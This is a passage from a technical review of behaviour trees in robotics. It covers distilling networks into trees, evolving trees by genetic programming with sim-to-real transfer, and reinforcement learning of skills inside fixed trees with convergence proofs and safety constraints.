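Closer to robotics, Jeon, Kim and colleagues, in *Development of Explainable Ai Models Through Behavior Tree Transformation*, turn a ship's collision-avoidance network into a decision tree and then a behaviour tree. Experts can edit the tree, and the network then learns from the edited version. They report in the abstract that performance was maintained in simulation after the conversion, but give no figures there for how closely the tree and the network agree.

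The most detailed figures are for decision trees, which Colledanchise and Ögren's construction would turn into behaviour trees. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate the policy networks of simulated drones that capture targets on a grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 held-out cases, which came from the same kind of flight as the training cases.

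The remaining 2.1% can add up over a flight, which lasts up to 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's probability of an accident is at most the tree's probability plus 200 × 0.021, or 4.2. As they point out, the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore also flew the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%, against 0.3% calculated for the trees. The networks captured every target in 48.2% of episodes, against 43.8% for the trees. All of this assumes starting positions spread evenly over the grid, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts could give different safety results.

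High agreement between a tree and the network it was distilled from can also be uninformative. *ReShap* (2026) shows distilled trees for several game-playing networks, and two of these trees consist of a single leaf. One was distilled from a network that had chosen the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of the game MsPacman. A tree that always picks this action agrees perfectly with the recording but gives no information about when the network would do something else.

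A distilled policy's mistakes also take it to states that its teacher never visited. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, measured this for a small network that imitates a scripted player in a shooting game. The imitator disagreed with the script in 22.7% of the states it reached through its own play. After the researchers had the script label those states and retrained the imitator on them, the disagreement fell to 14.9%. Adding the same number of states from the script's own games did not give the same gain. Although this imitator was not a tree, a tree that controls a robot would drift in the same way.

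*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) describes the only test among these that deliberately leaves the visited states, though it involves neither robots nor behaviour trees. It tests rules extracted from the networks of simulated grazing creatures on randomly generated inputs. One short rule, which sends the creature towards the most grass if its age is below a limit that depends on the amount of grass, matched the network on about 99% of 512 such inputs. The researchers had first excluded networks that gave the same answer to at least 90% of random inputs, which guards against the single-leaf problem.

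The test would be easy to copy, since anyone can query a network on any input. But agreement in an unvisited state shows only that the conversion was accurate. The network had no training there either, so its choice may be as arbitrary as the minimiser's, and someone still has to decide whether the action is right. *Differentiable Synthesis of Behavior Tree Architectures and Execution Nodes* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns both the structure and the leaves of a tree directly from rewards, without a teacher. This removes the conversion error but doesn't settle what the tree does in states not visited in training.

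Another option is to detect when a task falls outside the data the tree was built from. *Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a kind of behaviour tree from the logs of a software agent, a language model that carries out computer tasks. A separate program first estimates whether the tree covers a new task. If not, the tree no longer controls the agent, and only a fixed set of safety checks still applies. The tree covered 86% of 500 software repair tasks, and the agent's overall success rate rose from 34.6% to 73.6%. On a robot arm, ILBERT similarly stops and asks about a distance outside its learned range. A delivery robot could do the same for the ten combinations missing from its table if it has a skill for asking.

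## Evolving trees in simulation and moving them to real robots

Banerjee's delivery robot learned a table of choices from rewards, and a separate program then converted the table into a tree. Genetic programming searches among complete trees directly. The designer supplies a list of skills and conditions and a way to score each run. The search takes many runs, because the program has to try a tree to find out how good it is, so researchers do it in simulation. The winning tree then has to control a real robot, which never behaves quite like the simulated one. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap.

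### One generation, step by step

The search starts from a population of random trees. Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Behavior Trees with Genetic Programming in Unpredictable Environments*, started with 30 trees of four nodes each. The program then repeats these steps, in their case 8,000 times:

1. It runs every tree in the simulator and scores it.
2. It picks parents by tournament, which means pairing trees at random and keeping the better one of each pair. A mediocre tree can survive if it meets a worse one, and this keeps useful parts in circulation.
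3. In crossover, it copies two parents and swaps a random subtree of one copy with a random subtree of the other.
4. In mutation, it adds, deletes or replaces a random node.
5. It chooses the next generation from the parents and offspring together, and always carries over the best few.

As subtrees are interchangeable, crossover always produces a program that runs. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cube in a box, and two of the trees in the population are these:

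- Parent A: Sequence
  - Selector
    - Cube in hand?
    - Pick cube
  - Open gripper
- Parent B: Sequence
  - Move arm to rest position
  - Place cube in box

The program happens to swap "open gripper" with "place cube in box":

- Child 1: Sequence
  - Selector
    - Cube in hand?
    - Pick cube
  - Place cube in box
- Child 2: Sequence
  - Move arm to rest position
  - Open gripper

To score them, take the formula from Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Planning and Learning of Behavior Trees for Robotic Assembly*:

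score = −Σ max(0, d − 0.4) − 0.1·L − 10·T − 50·X

Here d is each object's final distance from its goal in millimetres, and L is the number of nodes. T is 1 if time ran out, and X is 1 if the tree ended in failure. A run ends after 200 ticks, when the root returns failure, or when it returns success twice in a row. The cube starts 300 mm from its goal.

| Tree | What the arm does | Nodes | Score |
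| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent A | Lifts the cube and drops it in the same place until time runs out | 5 | −310.1 |
| Parent B | Tries to place a cube it isn't holding, and fails | 3 | −349.9 |
| Child 1 | Puts the cube in the box, takes it out and puts it back until time runs out | 5 | −10.5, if time runs out just after a placement |
| Child 2 | Rests with an open gripper and returns success twice | 3 | −299.9 |

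Child 2 scores better than both parents by doing nothing. Child 1 is nearly right, but it doesn't check whether the job is done. The penalty for running out of time and the rule about two successes both work against trees like this one. If later mutations put "cube in box?" in front, under a new selector, the tree has seven nodes, stops at the right moment and scores −0.7.

The penalty on size counters bloat, the tendency of evolved programs to fill up with nodes that do nothing. It has to be small, because at 100 points per node instead of 0.1, the idle three-node tree would score −599.6 and beat the working seven-node tree, which would score −700. In *Learning of Behavior Trees for Autonomous Agents* (2015), Colledanchise, Parasuraman and Ögren instead removed unnecessary nodes at the end. They evolved trees that play a Mario game, and their program first tries each single action and uses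 genetic programming only if none raises the score.

Styrud and colleagues also changed the crossover step so that it copies a subtree from one parent into the other without removing anything. They found swapping subtrees much less efficient, probably because removing part of a tree rarely improves it.

### A simulator without physics

In the 2020 study, a mobile robot with an arm had to carry a cube from one table to another. It had to work out its own position, tuck in its arm before driving, and tilt its head down to see the cube. Running the search in Gazebo, a physics simulator, took more than a month on a powerful gaming computer.

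The researchers replaced Gazebo with a state machine that has no physics. For each skill, it looks up the current state and draws an outcome using probabilities they chose. The search then took minutes, although it needed about 400,000 runs to converge. At the highest failure setting, the probability was 0.4 that a grasp failed, 0.2 that a placement failed, and 0.1 that the robot dropped the cube while driving.

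The search converged at every setting, and as the risks rose the trees grew and repeated the same skill. Repetition helps because a selector with two copies of "pick" fails only if both attempts fail. Two copies succeed 84% of the time, and three succeed about 94%. The search still found a solution with 27 useless skills added to the list.

In another experiment, the robot could choose between a long, safe route and a short one past people, where it might lose the cube (probability 0.2) or lose track of its position (0.4). The researchers subtracted 150 points times the estimated failure probability of the skills used from each tree's score, and the evolved tree took the safe route. If the two risks add up, the penalty for one trip on the short route is 90 points, nearly as much as the 100-point reward for placing the cube. Whether the robot avoids the short route therefore depends on the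 size of the penalty, which the designer picks.

Iovino and colleagues report that the evolved trees also solved the task in Gazebo, but they give no success rates there and did not use a real robot. The trees recover from the listed faults in the form the researchers modelled. In the state machine, for example, a dropped cube reappears on the first table, so a tree can recover by driving back there. A real cube would be on the floor somewhere along the way.

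### Starting from a planner's tree

The 2021 study tested whether including one tree from a planner in the first population speeds up evolution. The planner uses backward chaining and does not account for collisions or balance. In four tasks, a simulated gripper had to assemble Duplo bricks. The program always kept the planned tree in the population. Low-scoring trees rarely become parents, so in two variants the program raised the planned tree's score to match the best tree's while choosing parents.

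| Task | What the planner didn't know | What evolution added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack three bricks and press them together | Nothing important | A slightly smaller tree |
| Build a U-shape with a long brick on top | The long brick must go on last | A solution, and faster learning from the planned tree than from random ones |
| Raise an unbalanced brick to a given height | The structure falls over without a wider base | A solution, but the planned tree was no help |
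| Swap bricks that block each other, as in the Towers of Hanoi | The moves collide | A solution, reached faster when the planned tree's score was raised |

The planned tree helped when it had the right parts in the wrong order. In the third task, only a few individual skills from it appeared in the final solution. The search also got stuck early in this task because one skill can put the brick just below its target. Improving on that result requires a whole new subtree, and the intermediate steps earn no reward.

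Evolution usually converged within about 10,000 runs. With around 30 nodes to choose from, there are about 30¹⁰ (590 trillion) ways to fill a ten-node tree, so the score must guide the search well. Each curve averages only five or ten repetitions.

The researchers then ran the solutions on a real ABB YuMi arm, hard-coding the brick positions and translating the skills into the robot's own language. The gripper moved to the same targets as in simulation, but the robot did not run exact copies of the trees. This shows that the evolved order of moves was physically possible. It does not test how the tree would react to a misplaced brick, and the ability to react to such changes is the main reason for using a behaviour tree.

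### Getting a good score in the wrong way

In early tests of the balancing task, evolution produced trees that never let go of the bricks. The score measured only the bricks' final positions, so a tree could score well by having the gripper hold an unbalanced brick at the right height. Styrud and colleagues added a penalty of 100 for holding a brick at the end of the run.

Some trees for the stacking task repeatedly dropped the bricks onto the table instead of pressing them together. This also worked on the real robot, but not reliably, since bricks sometimes bounced away or came apart. Dropping looked more reliable in simulation because the simulator was deterministic, so a drop that worked once worked every time, and the program ran each tree only once. Small random changes to the starting positions would have shown that dropping was unreliable, and the researchers suggest adding them in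 future work.

Each correction addresses an exploit that somebody noticed. The holding penalty was easy to add because a person watching the simulation could see what was wrong, but a tree that relies on a lucky bounce may be harder to spot.

### Starting from a demonstration

*A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Iovino, Styrud and colleagues, 2023) combined evolution with the ABB method for learning trees from demonstrations, so the helpful tree came from a person. The user moves a simulated gripper with the keyboard and can stop the evolution at any time to add a demonstration. The gripper has no arm and teleports to a point above its target. The simulator models contact and gravity and runs 100 times faster than real time, so 50 generations take about 15 minutes.

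In the first experiment, evolution first learned to stack two boxes. The user then added a third box to the goal and demonstrated only the last step. With that demonstration, the search adapted faster and ended with a smaller tree and a higher score than without it.

The task in the second experiment was to place a box across two others, but none of the 61 behaviours available to evolution used that position. Trees evolved without the demonstration could only put the box on top of one of the two, and the demonstration supplied the missing placement.

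The third experiment shows that a hard task may need a lot of help. Three boxes started in a stack in the wrong order, so the robot had to unstack them first. After 100 generations, the boxes were in the kit but in the wrong arrangement. The user then demonstrated unstacking once, which was enough because it didn't matter where the boxes went. The researchers also added a reward for unstacking, and the user chose where in the tree to put the demonstrated part. Evolution then solved the task within 200 more generations. Because the three kinds of help were combined, the experiment can't show how much the demonstration contributed.

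The tree from the first experiment ran on a real YuMi without modification, using a camera and printed markers to locate the boxes. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the 2021 test, because the robot ran the tree itself and measured the positions. However, Iovino and colleagues give no success rate, and they refer to the earlier demonstration study for the tree's response to interference. They present the system as a tool for people without programming skills but had not yet tested it with them.

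### Sixty people and an assistant

In 2026, Styrud and colleagues tested an interface with users. Participants built trees in a drag-and-drop editor with an assistant that combined four methods. The language model GPT-4 turned written instructions into goal conditions and supplied missing preconditions, and a planner expanded the goal into a tree. Genetic programming then changed the tree's structure while the participant worked, and Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning numbers in few trials, could adjust its parameters. *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming* (2025) describes a similar combination of a language model and genetic programming.

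The 60 participants were mostly engineering or computing students and professional developers, and they rated their familiarity with behaviour trees at 2.1 out of 5. Each participant did three simulated tasks, such as setting a table or sorting rubbish, with 15 minutes per task. Everyone used the full version, a manual version without an assistant, and one version with a single method removed. A score of 0 corresponds to a two-node tree that does nothing, and 100 is the best score any participant reached.

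| Version | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Full assistant | 91.1 |
| Without Bayesian optimisation | 90.4 |
| Assistant alone, after a person had set the goal | 88.1 |
| Without genetic programming | 82.0 |
| Without the planner | 43.4 |
| Without the language model | 39.9 |
| Manual editing only | 30.2 |

The assistant had a large and clear benefit, but the contribution of genetic programming is unclear because the difference of about nine points could easily be due to chance. Only 15 people used the version without genetic programming, and the planner had usually solved most of the task before evolution began. The researchers also note that learning methods need more than 15 minutes and that a real user could leave them running overnight.

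After setting the goal, the person contributed only three points, though this was statistically significant. Some participants made things worse by rejecting a suggestion that already solved the task and then failing to find their own solution. One participant wrote that an assistant "seemed like it was out to get me".

The researchers kept the tasks deterministic because pilot tests had suggested that random events would be too hard for beginners. As a result, the study does not measure whether people can build trees that recover from failures. Its score might discourage such trees, because it subtracts points whenever the tree returns to an action further left than the last one it ran, as it would when going back for a dropped cube. All testing took place in simulation. A current language model might also change how much the other methods add.

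### Building trees from a grammar

Evolution edits finished trees, so it can waste runs testing trees that make no sense. The ABB researchers use rules to exclude some of these, such as trees with two identical conditions side by side. Scheide, Best and Hollinger go further in *Learning Behavior Trees for Robotic Task Planning by Monte Carlo Search*, searching only among trees that a formal grammar (a set of replacement rules) can produce. In their grammar, the root is a selector over sequences, conditions come before actions, and each subtree uses only skills and conditions from one related group.

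To build a branch for disarming sea mines, the search first replaces the start symbol with a selector over several unfinished sequences. It assigns one of them to the "mines" group, adds slots for a condition and an action, and fills these with "mine found?" and "disarm". At each step it favours replacements that led to good rewards before, completes the rest of the tree, and runs it in a simulator. Different orders of replacement can produce the same tree, so the search records them as paths to a shared node and counts a reward for all of them. It restarts periodically and adds the best subtrees so far to the grammar as new rules.

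The test used a simulated marine robot that looks for targets, disarms mines and retrieves objects. The learned tree had working branches for reporting finds, disarming mines and wandering at random, but none for retrieving objects. A hand-made tree was more complete. The search often found good branches without putting them in the same tree. In the later *Behavior Tree Learning for Robotic Task Planning through Monte Carlo DAG Search*, Scheide, Best and Hollinger added simulated annealing, a gradual reduction in the randomness of a search, to combine them sooner. Evolutionary methods can combine branches through crossover, which joins a branch from one tree to a branch from another.

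### A drone that looks for a window

The ABB trees choose among skills that handle their own movements. The tree on the DelFly, the flapping-wing drone with the five-entry blackboard, sets the rudder directly, so it has no skill layer to reduce the effect of errors in the simulated flight.

In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues at Delft University of Technology evolved a tree that makes a 20-gram drone search a room for an open window and fly through it. The drone has two tiny cameras and estimates how close objects are from how far they shift between the two images, a measure called disparity. A separate detector looks for a window-like area of low disparity.

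A flight through the window scored 1. Any other flight scored 1/(1 + 3e), where e was the final distance from the window's centre in metres, so a drone that ended 1 m away got 0.25. The population had 100 trees, each flew six times per generation, and evolution ran for 150 generations. Early trees had about 5,000 nodes on average. The best final tree had 32, and only 8 remained after the researchers removed the ones without effect. Its strategy is simple:

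- By default, turn slightly right.
- If a wall is near, turn hard right.
- If the detector sees a window, turn moderately left.

The researchers compared it with their hand-designed tree, which has 22 nodes according to their text and 26 according to their table.

| | Evolved tree | Hand-made tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in 250 simulated flights | 88% | 82% |
| Success on the real drone before adjustment | None | None |
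| Flights needed for adjustment | 3 | 8 |
| Success in 26 real flights after adjustment | 54% | 46% |

The real drone differed from its model in several ways. It could turn within a radius of 0.5 m instead of 1.25 m, its controls responded faster and less symmetrically, and air currents near the window pushed it sideways. The test room was also smaller, at 5 by 5 m instead of 8 by 8 m.

The researchers first adjusted only the final approach to the window, which didn't work. The evolved strategy depends on the whole flight, because the turns away from the walls position the drone for the left turn through the window. The researchers then adjusted the tree one part at a time so that each part behaved as it had in simulation.

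| Part of the tree | Problem on the real drone | Adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node 7, the window test | The detector never gave a value as low as the threshold of 69, where lower means more certain | Raise the threshold until a window triggers the test and other places rarely do |
| Node 3, the wall test | In simulation the drone turned about 4 m from a wall, which is too far in a 5 m room | Change the threshold so that it turns at about 2.5 m |
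| The turn command | The real drone turned too tightly | Scale the command so that the turn is as wide as in simulation |

Three flights of about three minutes each were enough to adjust the thresholds. The researchers could do this because each threshold refers to something a person can observe, such as the distance at which the drone starts to turn. They argue that a neural network would have needed retraining because its weights have no such observable meaning. That is plausible, but they did not evolve a network for comparison.

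In real flight, the evolved tree succeeded 14 times and the hand-made tree 12 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The hand-made tree had a known flaw: it could turn either way at a wall and so got caught in corners, which ended 4 of its 26 flights. The researchers had seen this in simulation and left it in as a typical human error, though they knew of ways to correct it. If they had fixed it and the drone had succeeded in those four flights, the hand-made tree would have had 16 successes to the evolved tree's 14. The firmer result is that both trees went from no successes to about half after a few minutes of adjustment. A pilot controlled the drone's height throughout.

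Here, too, evolution optimised only what the score measured. The score did not include time or a safe margin, so the evolved tree took longer to find the window in simulation, 40 seconds against 32, and came through it closer to the edge. The tree lines the robot up by keeping a fixed distance from the walls and never uses the window's position in the image. This works in a square room with the window in the middle of one wall, but Scheper and colleagues expect the tree to have more trouble in other rooms and recommend varying the room during evolution.

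They also concluded that the rudder was a poor choice of output. If the tree had set a turn rate and a separate controller had worked out the rudder angle, the error in the simulated turning radius would have mattered less.

The evolution started from random trees and took place entirely in simulation, although Colledanchise and colleagues later described the drone as improving a hand-made tree while it flew.

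### Twenty robots, trees and neural networks

*Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot et al., 2020) compares behaviour trees with neural networks, which the drone study did not do. The experiment used 20 e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots, in a walled arena for two-minute missions. In foraging, the robots travel between food sources and a nest, and the score is the number of trips they complete. In aggregation, as many robots as possible must gather on one of two black areas.

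The Maple method assembled behaviour trees from six ready-made behaviours, such as "move towards the light", and six conditions. Chocolate built state machines from the same behaviours and conditions. EvoStick evolved the 50 weights of a neural network that connects the sensors directly to the wheels. Each method had 50,000 simulation runs and produced ten controllers, and each controller then ran once in simulation and once on the real robots.

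| Mission | In simulation | On the real robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | All three similar | Neural networks significantly worse than trees and state machines |
| Aggregation | Neural networks significantly better | Neural networks significantly worse |

All three methods performed worse on real robots than in simulation, and the neural networks' performance fell the most. In simulated foraging, the networks drove the robots in circles that passed through a food source and the nest. On the real robots, the circles were much smaller, and the robots clustered near the light. The DelFly had a similar problem with its turns, but the researchers could find the turn command in its behaviour tree and rescale it.

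Trees and state machines performed about equally, so the ready-made behaviours probably matter more than the tree. These behaviours leave the search fewer ways to exploit peculiarities of the simulator. This fits the DelFly researchers' regret about the rudder. Maple samples many trees, drops those that do significantly worse than others, and samples new ones near the survivors, rather than using genetic programming. The neural networks therefore differed from the trees in search method as well as structure, which complicates the comparison.

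Other groups have evolved behaviour trees for robot swarms with genetic programming proper. The survey by Iovino and colleagues lists work on sixteen e-pucks that push a frisbee and on a foraging swarm of Kilobots, which are simpler than e-pucks.

Maple's trees also lack much of what makes behaviour trees useful. An e-puck can't detect whether a behaviour such as "explore" has succeeded or failed, so every action returns running, and each behaviour continues until the one condition attached to it comes true. This keeps the search space small, and with only 5,000 simulation runs the trees were better at foraging than the state machines. With 200,000 runs the state machines did better, because they used a strategy in which robots stay out of the nest while they look for food. That strategy requires more than one condition to end a behaviour.

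## Training skills by reinforcement inside a fixed tree

Maple's designers supplied the skills and let a program assemble the tree. An engineer can instead write the tree and let the robot learn by trial and error what to do inside some of its leaves. Any guarantees from the tree's structure might then still hold after learning.

Pereira and Engel (2015) described an early version in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*. Their learning action node learns how to do one job, such as grasping, from states, actions and rewards that the engineer defines. The learning composite node learns which of its children to tick. They tested both on a simulated agent in a burning building, which had to save any victim in each room, put out any fire with the right one of three extinguishers, and move on. When the agent learned only the choice of extinguisher, it always did these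 jobs in the right order, because the tree fixed the order. When it learned the order too, it got 97% to 99% of them right, counting its early mistakes.

Pereira and Engel treat a behaviour tree as a special case of an established framework for reinforcement learning with subtasks, and conclude that nested learning nodes converge. Convergence means that the learned value estimates settle, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole tree reaches its goal. Their test could not show the difference because it involved rescuing victims, who stay rescued. In other tasks, one skill can undo the work of another.

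### Which skill runs where

In the definition of a tree as a pair (π, r), the return status r divides the set of all states X into a running region R, a success region S and a failure region F. For a sequence of two trees, the combined regions are

S₀ = S₁ ∩ S₂, F₀ = F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂), R₀ = R₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ R₂)

For a selector, success and failure swap roles.

Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, also define an influence region Iᵢ for each node, which contains the states where the node can affect what the robot does. The root's influence region is all of X. A first child has the same influence region as its parent. A later child's influence region is the part of its left neighbour's influence region where that neighbour succeeds (under a sequence) or fails (under a selector). Skill i controls the robot in its operating region, Ωᵢ = Iᵢ ∩ Rᵢ. The operating regions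 of the leaves never overlap, and together with S₀ and F₀ they cover every state.

Take the tree from the dropped-cube example, an ordinary sequence of two children. The first is a selector with "cube in hand?" and "pick cube", and the second is "carry to delivery table". If neither skill ever returns failure, the regions are:

| Region | States |
| --- | --- |
| Ω₁, where "pick cube" runs | Cube not in hand |
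| Ω₂, where "carry" runs | Cube in hand, robot not at the table |
| S₀, where the tree has succeeded | Cube in hand, robot at the table |

### The condition for reaching the goal

Number the skills 1 to N in the order in which they should run. For each skill, define a convergence set that contains its own operating region, those of all later skills, and the goal:

Cᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ω_N ∪ S₀

Ögren and Sprague prove that the robot reaches S₀ from any state in C₁ if two conditions hold:

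1. Skill i never takes the state out of Cᵢ.
2. There is a time τ such that no skill stays in its operating region for longer than τ.

Every switch then leads to a later skill or to the goal, so the robot switches at most N times and finishes the whole task within Nτ. In the example, C₁ contains every state and C₂ contains the states with the cube in hand. If picking takes up to 20 seconds and carrying up to 10, then τ is 20 and the robot finishes within 40 seconds, as long as it never drops the cube while carrying it.

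In a backward-chained tree, an engineer can read the first condition directly from the nodes. An active constraint condition of a skill is any condition, apart from the skill's own preconditions, that has to succeed for the tree to run the skill. The tree reaches its goal if every skill achieves its effect in finite time and stays inside

⋂ Sⱼ, for all j in ACC(i)

where ACC(i) is the set of active constraint conditions of skill i. In the 14-node tree for cube 2, "move to delivery" has one such condition, "cube 2 in hand?", and the other three skills have none.

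Occasional accidents do not prevent success. With N skills, if every switch goes forward with probability at least p, the expected number of switches is at most N/pᴺ, or about 2.5 for two skills and p = 0.9. The tree gets stuck only if a skill systematically undoes earlier work, which a learned skill may do.

### A carrying skill that drops the cube

Suppose an engineer trains "carry" by itself, with a reward of 10 for arriving at the table and a penalty of 0.1 per second. The table is 10 m away. The robot drives at 1 m/s with the cube and at 2 m/s without it.

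| What the skill does | Time | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the cube and drives | 10 s | 9.0 |
| Opens the gripper and drives | 5 s | 9.5 |

Learning therefore favours opening the gripper, and in its own training the skill arrives every time. Inside the tree, the following happens:

1. "Pick cube" grasps the cube, and "cube in hand?" succeeds.
2. "Carry" runs and opens the gripper.
3. At the next tick "cube in hand?" fails, so "pick cube" runs again.

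The robot repeats this forever without moving the cube. "Carry" has left C₂, which breaks the first condition of the proof. The tree's structure is correct, and each skill does what it was rewarded for.

### Rewards taken from the rest of the tree

One remedy is to put the tree's requirements into the reward. In *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021) give a skill a large reward for achieving its effect, a small penalty per time step, and a further penalty whenever it violates an active constraint condition. They can also end the training episode at the violation. The rest of the tree then restores the condition before training resumes, so the skill is trained from the states it will encounter in use.

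In the cube example, ending the episode is enough, because a robot that drops the cube can no longer collect the 10 points. A penalty alone must be large enough to bring the score for dropping the cube below 9.0. A single deduction of 0.3 would leave it at 9.2.

Their test used Minecraft, where the agent has to stay away from fire and hostile creatures and find food by killing a cow with a sword. The "chase cow" skill has three active constraint conditions: safe from fire, safe from hostiles, and has sword. They trained this skill and "defeat hostile" for 2 million time steps in each of four ways, then ran the whole tree for 1,000 episodes per scenario.

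| Training | Fight a hostile: episodes with violations | Steps to finish | Find food: episodes with violations | Steps to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the effect only | 20.8% | 446 | 100% | 952 |
| Penalty of 10 | 5.6% | 422 | 18.6% | 303 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 3.4% | 437 | 1.1% | 184 |
| Penalty of 1,000 and episode ends | 2.9% | 460 | 0% | 176 |

In the first scenario the agent sometimes stepped into the fire, but it could step out quickly, so preventing this saved no time. In the second, an agent trained without the constraints came too close to a hostile and had to fight it before reaching the cow. The paper's table lists these violations as fire, but its text attributes them to the hostile. The agent eventually won those fights, so the fivefold difference reflects delay, not endless loops.

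The last row combines a larger penalty with ending the episode, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The 0% was measured over 1,000 episodes, and a true violation rate of about 0.3% could still produce that result. A penalty discourages violations during training but doesn't rule them out afterwards.

### Handing over in a good state

A skill can respect every condition and still leave the next skill with a bad starting state. Kartašev and Ögren (2023), in *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees*, simulated a ball that has to move to a box and then push it into a goal area. They trained "move to box" to arrive quickly, and it learned to arrive at high speed. A simple hand-written pushing skill could not handle that speed, and its results got worse as the first skill improved.

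The researchers replaced the fixed reward for arriving with γ·v(s), where v(s) is the expected total future reward for the pushing skill starting from the arrival state s. The results come from 10,000 episodes per combination.

| Pushing skill | Fixed reward for arriving | Reward based on the next skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 39.6% success | 96.7% success |
| Learned | 95.2% success | 99.9% success |

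A single network trained on the whole task succeeded in 98.8% of episodes, so this task did not need a tree. The researchers chose the task because it is easy to analyse. They prove that training the last skill first and working backwards gives the best possible overall policy. The proof assumes that the optimal policy crosses from each region to later ones and never returns. It also assumes exact values for v, but in the experiment a neural network estimated v.

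### Progress constraints

A penalty leaves the forbidden action available. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* removes it from the list of actions. The method trains the skills in their intended order. For each skill it does the following:

1. It labels every recorded state x with a number l(x), which is positive if x lies in the skill's convergence set Cᵢ. The tree's own conditions are enough to decide this.
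2. It trains a neural network, the feasibility estimator Q(x, u), to predict whether the robot can still stay in Cᵢ after taking action u in state x.
3. It trains the skill by reinforcement learning and, at each step, blocks every action with Q(x, u) below zero.
4. It adds the new recordings to the data for the next skill's estimator.

A skill may appear in several places in the tree. For example, a warehouse robot can use the same "move" skill to approach an item and to carry it away. The program checks which operating region the robot is in and applies that region's constraint, so the robot has to keep hold of the item only when carrying it away.

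The estimator has to look ahead because some actions cause a violation only later. It learns from the equation

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min[l(x), max Q(x′, u′)]

where x′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions u′, and γ is slightly below 1. The minimum preserves the worst label on the way, and the maximum assumes that the robot does its best to avoid trouble.

In the first test, a simulated point robot has to reach a goal on a plane with an unsafe region. Beside that region is a slope where the robot slides into it whatever it does. If the label is 1 in the convergence set and −1 outside, and γ = 0.9, then Q is −1 in the unsafe region and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on the last step of the slope. If the slope is one step long, Q for stepping onto it is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.62, so the program blocks that action although the slope itself is still safe.

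By the same arithmetic, an action that makes a violation unavoidable n steps later gets the value 1 − 2γⁿ. The program would allow the action when this value is positive, which happens from n = 7 with γ = 0.9 and from n = 69 with γ = 0.99. The equation is exact only as γ approaches 1.

In the planar task, the constrained robot learned in about 100,000 steps, compared with about a million when trained with penalties. A robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without a tree drove straight through the unsafe region. With a tree but no constraints, the goal skill drove the robot into the region, the safety skill drove it out, and the two alternated indefinitely. The constrained goal skill never entered the unsafe region, even during training, but its estimator had learned from recordings of the safety skill operating inside that region.

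The second test took place in a simulated warehouse, where a mobile robot collects and delivers items while a forklift drives around. The robot chooses among 6,250 combinations of wheel, arm and suction commands. Each row below summarises 1,000 episodes.

| Training of the skills | Success | Ran out of time | Episodes with a dropped item | Episodes too close to the forklift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
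| Own subgoals only | 78% | 3% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| Own subgoals, constraints added afterwards | 44% | 31% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| With penalties | 83% | 1% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| With penalties, constraints added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| With constraints from the start | 93% | 0% | 0% | 19.3% |

Constraints need to be present during training. In the second row, where they were not, the robot stops dropping items, but many episodes time out because a skill that had learned to finish by dropping an item can no longer finish. The constraint enforces only the first condition of the convergence proof, so reinforcement learning still has to satisfy the second.

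The robot never violated the constraint on holding the item in these episodes, but it violated the forklift constraint in almost one in five. This is probably because the robot decides when to release its suction cup but has no control over the forklift, whose movements the estimator has to infer from data. At least 12% of episodes included a forklift violation and still counted as successes, so the 93% success rate does not measure safety.

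### What the proof covers

The convergence theorem and the result that an exact Q gives a safe choice of actions are both proved. However, the trained network only approximates Q, using whatever states the recordings contain, and the 2026 researchers name insufficient data as the method's main limitation. The claims that a trained skill stays in Cᵢ and finishes in time therefore rest on a learned estimate.

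An engineer with an accurate mathematical model of the robot can prove the first of these claims using control barrier functions, as Ögren and Sprague describe. The engineer expresses the set as h(x) ≥ 0 and allows only controls that keep h from falling below zero. If two requirements conflict, the robot gives up the one with lower priority in the tree.

Another way to obtain a proof is to leave the learned skill unrestricted and limit when it may run. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, use a sequence with three children:

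- Selector
  - Safety OK?
  - Emergency controller
- Selector
  - Time limit not reached?
  - Conventional controller
- Learned controller

The emergency controller takes over near the unsafe region, at a margin larger than the distance the system can travel in one time step. The learned controller never runs again after the time limit. The proof that the system reaches the goal makes no assumption about the quality of the neural network, but it requires a conventional controller that already reaches the goal. That controller must also work from any state in which the emergency controller leaves the system, without triggering the emergency controller again. If no such controller exists, which is a common reason for learning one, the safety proof still holds but the proof of reaching the goal does not.

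The researchers tried this on a simulated cart that swings up a pole. Their network imitated computed optimal movements.

| Controller | Time to upright | Total push (N·s) | Proved to reach the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network alone | 10.3 s | 3.73 | No |
| Conventional controller alone | 20.2 s | 8.40 | Yes |
| Combined tree | 14.8 s | 4.48 | Yes |

With the guarantee, the combined tree used about 20% more effort than the network alone, but little more than half as much as the conventional controller.

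### Learning a few numbers on a real arm

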